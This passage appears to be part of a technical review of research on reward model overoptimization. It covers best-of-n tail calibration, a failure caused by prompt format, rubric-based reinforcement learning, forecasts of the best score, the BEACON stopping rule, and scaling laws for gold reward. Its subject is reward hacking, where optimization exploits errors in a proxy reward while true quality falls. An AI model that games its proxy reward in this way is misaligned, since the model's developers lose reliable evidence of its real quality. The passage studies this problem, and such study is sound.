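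The wrong programs with high scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and include an explanation. They were less likely to contain examples or tests. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores.

The tail excess also depended on which language model wrote the code. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models in the table also had positive excesses for some language models and negative ones for others. An n that is safe for one language model may therefore be harmful for another.

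### The shape of the scores does not predict failure

Gui and colleagues tested whether a developer could have predicted these failures from the scores alone. They split the prompts for each combination into two halves, chose the best n up to 32 on one half, and checked on the other whether stopping there gave more correct answers than n = 32. Repeating this with the halves swapped brought the total to 130 tests. Stopping early clearly helped in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA.

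They compared three predictors of these nine cases by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk value to a random case where stopping early helped than to a random case where it did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail calibration (negative tail excess) | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
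| Spread of the upper tail of the scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The spread of the score tail did no better than guessing. Its AUC is below 0.5, but the interval includes 0.5, so a narrow tail isn't a reliable warning sign either. Tail calibration's AUC is 0.628 higher than the spread's, with an interval from 0.384 to 0.858.

The identity shows that the result depends only on Q. The same histogram of scores is compatible with a Q that keeps rising up to the highest scores and with one that falls sharply there. Predicting failure therefore requires knowing how many of the top-scoring responses are good, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

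Some measure of shape might still happen to correlate with failure among real reward models. This experiment tested only one measure, and Gui and colleagues could not test the tail estimate that Hsu and colleagues use because it requires a known maximum score.

Tail calibration and ranking accuracy both require correctness labels, and the data do not show that one predicts better than the other. The difference in AUC is 0.012, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.042. With only nine positive cases, the comparison could detect only a much larger difference.

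Tail calibration has the advantage that it can help set a limit on n. Doing so raised the share of correct answers on the six failing combinations by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using n = 32. The softer version of best-of-n, tuned on the same data, produced nearly the same gain.

### A failure that depended on the prompt format

A controlled experiment shows how easily the top of the curve can change. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, and four reward models scored the same answers with and without the question, so only the scoring could change the results.

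When the reward models saw the questions, none had a statistically supported decline. Without the questions, one did: Tulu-3 8B. Two further versions tested whether the missing question was responsible, one with the text "[Question omitted]" in its place and one with a question from a different problem:

| What Tulu-3 8B received | Pairs ranked correctly | Excess in the top 1% (percentage points) | Best n | Loss by n = 256 (percentage points) |
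|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the 6.0-point loss is statistically supported (interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). Removing the question while keeping its place in the conversation did not reproduce this loss, so the missing information cannot fully explain it.

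The answer-only version also presented the answer as a message from the user, whereas the other versions presented it as the assistant's reply. A reward model trained to score assistants' replies may behave unpredictably when the reply appears in the user's place. This difference in format is likely part of the cause, although the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the missing question.

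Part of the loss could also come from the correctness check, which extracts a final answer from a box. In the failing version, the top 1% of answers were 2.6 percentage points less likely to contain a box than the rest. Some may have been correct but in the wrong format.

Ranking accuracy does not seem to determine true reward among the highest-scoring responses. On GSM8K, the same reward model, Tulu-3 8B, ranked only 56.9% of pairs correctly without the question, slightly fewer than on MATH. But its loss by n = 256 was 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

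### What a sample of 32 cannot show

Sampling 32 responses per prompt allows best-of-n estimates only up to n = 32. More prompts would make the estimate at each rank more precise, but would not extend the estimates to larger n.

Gui and colleagues bound what such a sample can miss. If two versions of Q differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of the gold reward. For example, a flaw that affects only the top 1 in 10,000 responses can change the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most 0.3 percentage points, but that of best-of-10,000 by up to 63 points.

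A rising curve never proves that more samples will keep helping, because for any finite set of responses, another possible Q gives nearly the same results up to that size and then returns to the average. The 59 combinations without a negative tail excess are evidence only about n up to 32, whereas Gao and colleagues used tens of thousands of samples.

Even within the 32 responses, measuring the tail excess on the top four is a compromise. The top four include the best-of-8 winner 70% of the time, but the best-of-32 winner is always the top response. Measuring only the top two comes closer to what best-of-32 selects but makes the estimate noisier. With the top two, the tail excess also became negative for one GPQA combination.

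### Errors among the best responses in reinforcement learning

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from best-of-n to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It measures gold reward by its quantile under the base policy, so a response with V = 0.9 beats 90% of random responses, and it assumes that proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ideal policy's mean gold reward is then an average of Q(u) with weights proportional to e^(u/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The highest-scoring responses therefore count most, as with best-of-n.

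Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β, so different errors are easy to compare. The table shows the win rate, the chance of beating a random response from the base policy, when the proxy reverses the order of some responses:

| Proxy | 1.3 nats | 2.9 nats | 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order throughout | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Worst 10% reversed | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
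| Worst 90% reversed | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Best 10% reversed | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A proxy reward that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly eventually performs almost as well as a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from reward errors on high-quality responses, and that ranking those responses correctly is enough for training to succeed.

The size of the harm depends on how far down the ranking the errors extend. Reversing the order of the top 10% of responses cannot push the win rate below 0.90 in the long run, because even the worst of them beats 90% of the others. The win rate would fall to 0.5 only if the proxy reversed the whole top half. A bad response that scores above the good ones, as on MBPP+, is a more dangerous error.

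The theory also treats the proxy score as a fixed function of gold reward, so equally good responses always get the same score. Viswanathan and colleagues found that real reward models often give such responses quite different scores. With this noise, a few bad responses can reach the top even if most equally bad responses get low scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and the proxy score was the weighted share of criteria that a response met. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and added criteria to distinguish them. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A final version used "great" responses from a wider range of models.

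They measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference, first between responses from a strong model and then between responses from a weak one. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each rubric and compared the result with Qwen3-8B:

| Rubric | Agreement, strong responses | Agreement, weak responses | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
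| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The clearest evidence comes from comparing one good pair with one great pair. The great pair gave lower agreement on weak responses but higher agreement on strong ones, and training with it worked better in both fields, as the theory predicts. The other comparisons are less informative because agreement usually rose for both weak and strong responses.

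In longer training runs, models trained with the initial rubrics or with one pair peaked early and declined quickly. Those trained with four diverse pairs declined much later. Scores on separate health and finance benchmarks, which use criteria written by experts, followed the same pattern, so GPT-4.1's preferences alone don't explain the decline.

It is less clear that the refined rubrics ranked strong responses more accurately. Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as a mistake, so a rubric with agreement below 50% was not necessarily worse than chance. If 30% of the strong pairs were tied, for example, the initial rubrics ranked 58% of the remaining pairs correctly. Adding criteria breaks ties, so some of the improvement may come from fewer ties rather than fewer wrong rankings. Reporting the two separately would show how much.

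## How well models built on these assumptions predict

A model can predict well despite false assumptions if its predictions don't depend on them. The proxy reward from best-of-n depends mainly on the upper part of the distribution of U. The gold reward also depends on how U and V vary together, which cannot be inferred from a fit to the scores alone.

Suppose 92.5% of the responses to a prompt have standard normal scores, and the other 7.5% are failures that score 2.95 points lower on average. This is the mixture that matched the most skewed gold scores in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues. Here are the average best scores, along with the forecasts from two Gaussians fitted to unlimited data:

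| | Best of 32 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 2.04 | 3.22 |
| Gaussian fitted to all scores | 2.40 | 3.88 |
| Gaussian fitted to the top 10% | 2.04 | 3.22 |

The failures widen the first Gaussian, so its forecasts are too high. The second Gaussian also doesn't match the prompt's score distribution, but it predicts the best score almost exactly because the top 10% contains hardly any failures. The lower scores matter little because the best response is rarely among them. The chance that all n responses fall in the bottom 80% is 11% for n = 10 and 0.08% for n = 32.

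### Forecasting the best score from a small sample

Li and colleagues predict the highest of N scores from a much smaller sample of m scores. They fit a Gaussian whose top 10% has the same mean and variance as the top 10% of the sample. If that Gaussian has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the forecast is μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

If the upper tail is exactly Gaussian, the error is provably very likely to be at most a constant times √(log N / m), plus a term that shrinks exponentially as N grows. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 therefore increases the main term by only 41%, and quadrupling m halves it. The constant depends on the unknown distribution, so this bound doesn't give a numerical margin of error.

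In their experiments, m was between 20 and 65, which leaves only about two to seven scores in the top 10%. With 65 Gaussian scores, the tail fit's forecast for best-of-1,000 has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 when the fit uses every score. Fitting all the scores produces a bias of 0.66 in the example above, so with 65 scores, the noise in the tail fit would cancel most of its advantage.

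The experiments used these forecasts to guide a search. For each problem, the method generates several 100-token beginnings, completes each one m times, and generates the remaining samples from the beginning with the highest predicted maximum score. With 1,000 samples per problem, the best scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 added up to 120.2 for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 92.9 for ordinary best-of-n. For Qwen2.5-7B, the totals were 256.0 with the search and 247.1 with best-of-n.

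The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper also reports totals of 133.9 for the Llama search with only 500 samples and 337.9 for Qwen with ordinary best-of-1,000.

In a separate comparison with 500 samples, choosing the beginning by its predicted maximum gave a total of 91.2, compared with 61.5 when choosing by average score. This supports modeling the upper tail. But these experiments did not measure how close the predictions came to the observed maxima, and a search can succeed with inaccurate predictions if they rank the beginnings correctly. The totals are also sums of proxy scores, so they don't show how many more problems the language models solved.

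### Deciding when to stop sampling

BEACON, a stopping rule developed by Wan and colleagues, makes a less demanding forecast. It starts with three responses and estimates the mean and spread of the prompt's scores, assuming they are Gaussian. It then calculates how much further sampling is likely to raise the best score, allowing for a penalty on each later sample. If the expected gain is no greater than the penalty for one more response, it stops. Otherwise it samples another response and repeats the calculation, up to 32 responses in total.

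These are the results with the Nemotron reward model. The mathematics figures are accuracies, and the instruction figures are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Language model | Task | Average samples | BEACON | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 15.8 | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Instructions | 14.5 | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 6.5 | 54.0% | 55.2% |
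| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | 7.8 | 33.5% | 36.0% |
| Grok-3-Mini | Mathematics | 5.0 | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Grok-3-Mini | Instructions | 4.0 | 92.8% | 94.0% |

BEACON used 51% to 88% fewer samples and performed slightly worse in every comparison. The mathematics tests contained only 120 problems, so chance could explain the differences on those tests.

The number of samples BEACON saves depends on the cost that the user assigns to each response. In a calibration test, a cost of 0.01 led to an average of 28.4 samples and an accuracy of 54.2%, while a cost of 0.5 led to 4.1 samples and 47.8%. A fairer test compares BEACON with a fixed n equal to its average number of samples. BEACON had higher accuracy and proxy reward in that comparison, which suggests that it can identify the prompts where extra samples help.

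This doesn't show that a Gaussian is the best choice, because the experiments did not test the stopping rule with another continuous distribution. Raman and colleagues usually allocated samples better with a flexible density estimate than with a Gaussian.

A rough approximation may be enough here because the rule rarely depends on scores far into the tail. The best of 32 Gaussian scores averages only 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. A type of response that occurs once in 10,000 samples would rarely affect the decision.

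### Curves for gold reward

Forecasting gold reward requires information about the joint distribution, or a curve fitted directly to measured gold rewards. Gao and colleagues used the second approach in 2022. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that these formulas described the average gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

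The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. For best-of-n, α sets the initial growth in gold reward and β its later decline. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain reaches its peak of 1.25 at 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues say it probably fails for very small divergences.

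"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its formulas by trying different ones on its data, but it also made one prediction in advance. The best-of-n formula, chosen from results up to n = 1,000, predicted the gold reward well in a later experiment up to n = 60,000. This was a shorter extrapolation than it sounds, because n grew by a factor of 60 but d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, grew by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

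The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. This made it possible to predict the peak gold reward for different sizes.

#### What the additive Gaussian model reproduces

If V and X are independent and Gaussian, the average proxy and gold rewards from best-of-n are both proportional to E(n). The ratio of E(n) to √KL is 1.28 at n = 2, 1.33 at n = 1,000 and 1.35 at n = 60,000. The model therefore predicts that both rewards grow almost linearly with √KL, and that gold reward grows more slowly. These predictions match the early part of the measured curves. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two slopes as the reward lost by selecting for independent noise.

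The model cannot reproduce the decline, so nothing in it corresponds to a positive β. A fitted β measures how quickly gold reward falls below the straight line but does not explain why it does.

The proxy reward was harder to predict than the gold reward. A straight line in √KL fit the best-of-n proxy rewards poorly, and the fitted curves underestimated proxy reward when extrapolated to high KL divergences. A good fit to gold reward is therefore not evidence that the proxy scores were Gaussian.

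The Gaussian model also poorly predicts how much divergence reinforcement learning will use. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ, the ideal policy at 5.9 nats raises the average proxy reward by 3.44σ, slightly more than the 3.24σ from best-of-1,000 at the same divergence. In practice, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Gao and colleagues explain that training can change a language model in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the reward. The ideal policy therefore gives only an upper limit on the gain at a given divergence.

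#### Other uses of the curve

Gao and colleagues also used the reinforcement learning curve to predict the effect of collecting new preference data and retraining the reward model during optimization. If there are k equal rounds whose distances add up to d, and the coefficients stay the same, then the gold reward increases by βd log k and its peak moves to k times the original distance. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when k is too large.

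The reinforcement learning curve also fits some experiments with direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure these models' win rates. The curve fit the win rates with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic function of KL divergence. But the curve eventually falls below zero, which win rates cannot do, so it can only be an approximation over a limited range.

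### Growth with the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons generally improved gold reward, but found no clear formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from their Gaussian theory. In their formula, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If only a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt, the data contains at most about 2pM suitable responses. When 2pM is large, the best of that many Gaussian draws is at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

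The test of the formula used 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, about a third of which involved coding. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each prompt. These were divided into 300 pairs, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled the preferred response in each pair. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were then trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

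They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For every proxy, they calculated the average gold reward of best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest average. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

Finally, they fitted a + b f(M) to the peak gold rewards at ten values of M, using four different functions f. The table shows R² for four of the ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method:

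| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten combinations, √log M had an R² between 0.947 and 0.992. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Each doubling of the data adds roughly the same amount to the peak gold reward as the previous doubling, or slightly less.

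The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better under both optimization methods. Statistical tests found no significant difference for the smallest proxy in any setting, but favored √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two functions are hard to distinguish because they have nearly the same shape over this range. Even if the peaks followed √log M perfectly, log M would still fit them with an R² of 0.998.

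#### What the fit tests

The regression tests how the peak gold reward changes with M. Many distributions could produce the same pattern, so the close fit is not evidence that gold rewards are Gaussian. The gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined were left-skewed, and they acknowledge that their results come from a setting that departs from their assumption.

The theory also differs from the experiment in assuming that the gold rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing some responses gives no information about the others. Taken literally, it would predict no gain on the test responses, because they did not appear in the training comparisons. Real reward models generalize because similar responses tend to have similar quality. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a simplified measure of this generalization, but they did not estimate it.

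Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore cannot show whether 300,000 comparisons on 100 prompts would work as well as the same number on 1,000.

The formula suggests that developers should let the KL divergence grow in proportion to log(pM). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase log(pM) by 6.2 nats. Since p is unknown, the formula does not give the right divergence for either dataset. The experiment found the best n by measuring gold reward, which a developer usually cannot do at scale.

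The fit also doesn't test overoptimization, because it uses only the peak of each curve. The theory assumes a calibrated proxy, and with such a proxy, allowing more divergence never lowers the optimal policy's average gold reward. The theory therefore predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues observed a fall.

### Limits that don't require a Gaussian

Some results of the Gaussian theory also hold for distributions that are skewed or have several peaks. A gold reward V with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if the average of e^(t(V−μ)) is at most e^(t²s²/2) for every t. Aouad and colleagues' limit of σ√(2K) requires only this inequality, so it becomes s√(2K) for any sub-Gaussian reward.

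Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to Russo and Zou's (2016) work on selection bias. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the sub-Gaussian condition to language model alignment.

Two equally common humps with means 0 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, have an overall standard deviation of 1.80. This mixture is sub-Gaussian with s = 1.80, so the limit is the same as for a single Gaussian with that standard deviation. At 2 nats, no policy can raise the average by more than 3.6 points.

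Left skew is even less of a problem, because the inequality only has to hold for positive t for the limit on gains to apply, and positive t gives more weight to high rewards. In the earlier mixture with 7.5% failures, the standard deviation is 1.27 and the limit at 2 nats is 2.53. The largest gain any policy could achieve is 2.18.

Bounded rewards are always sub-Gaussian, with s at most half the range. For a correctness check, s is at most 0.5, so a policy with a divergence of 0.5 nats can raise accuracy by at most 50 percentage points. Rewards with an exponential upper tail are not sub-Gaussian. With a standard deviation of 1 and a divergence of 1 nat, the mean of exponential rewards can rise by 2.15, which exceeds the Gaussian limit of 1.41.

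The limit also applies when the spread differs between prompts. If two equally common prompts have s = 1 and s = 3, the average gain is at most √5 × √(2K), where K is the average divergence and √5 is the root-mean-square of 1 and 3.

None of this requires knowing the joint distribution of U and V, because the limit applies to every policy within the permitted divergence, whichever proxy it optimizes. The limit therefore doesn't determine whether gold reward rises or falls. Applying the inequality with negative t gives a similar limit on losses, but this one depends on the lower tail. At 10 nats, a sub-Gaussian gold reward could rise or fall by up to 4.5s, a range too wide to predict the result of optimization.

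A sub-Gaussian tail does not guarantee that any policy can come close to the upper limit. For example, accuracy on a correctness check cannot exceed 100%, so it eventually stops rising as K grows.

### Which predictions survive

| Assumption | Measured departure | Predictions that survive | Predictions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for one prompt are Gaussian | Left skew and several humps | Best-of-n proxy reward from a large enough sample of the upper tail; limits for sub-Gaussian rewards | Accurate best-of-n forecasts from the mean and standard deviation of all scores |
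| The upper tail is Gaussian | No clear departure in the top 20% of scores for 11 partial answers | Proxy reward at sample sizes similar to those measured | Forecasts for much larger samples, if rare responses score far above the rest |
| All prompts have the same score distribution | A third to two thirds of the variance typically lies between prompts | Stopping rules fitted to each prompt; average limits that allow for different spreads | Within-prompt tail estimates from pooled scores |
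| The error is independent of quality and has constant variance | Scores often vary two to three times as much among wrong answers as among correct ones | Early growth of gold reward with √KL | A continued rise in gold reward |
| The proxy equals the expected gold reward given the training data | Gold reward falls while proxy reward rises | Slow growth of peak gold reward with the amount of data | Equal average proxy and gold rewards; a plateau instead of a fall |
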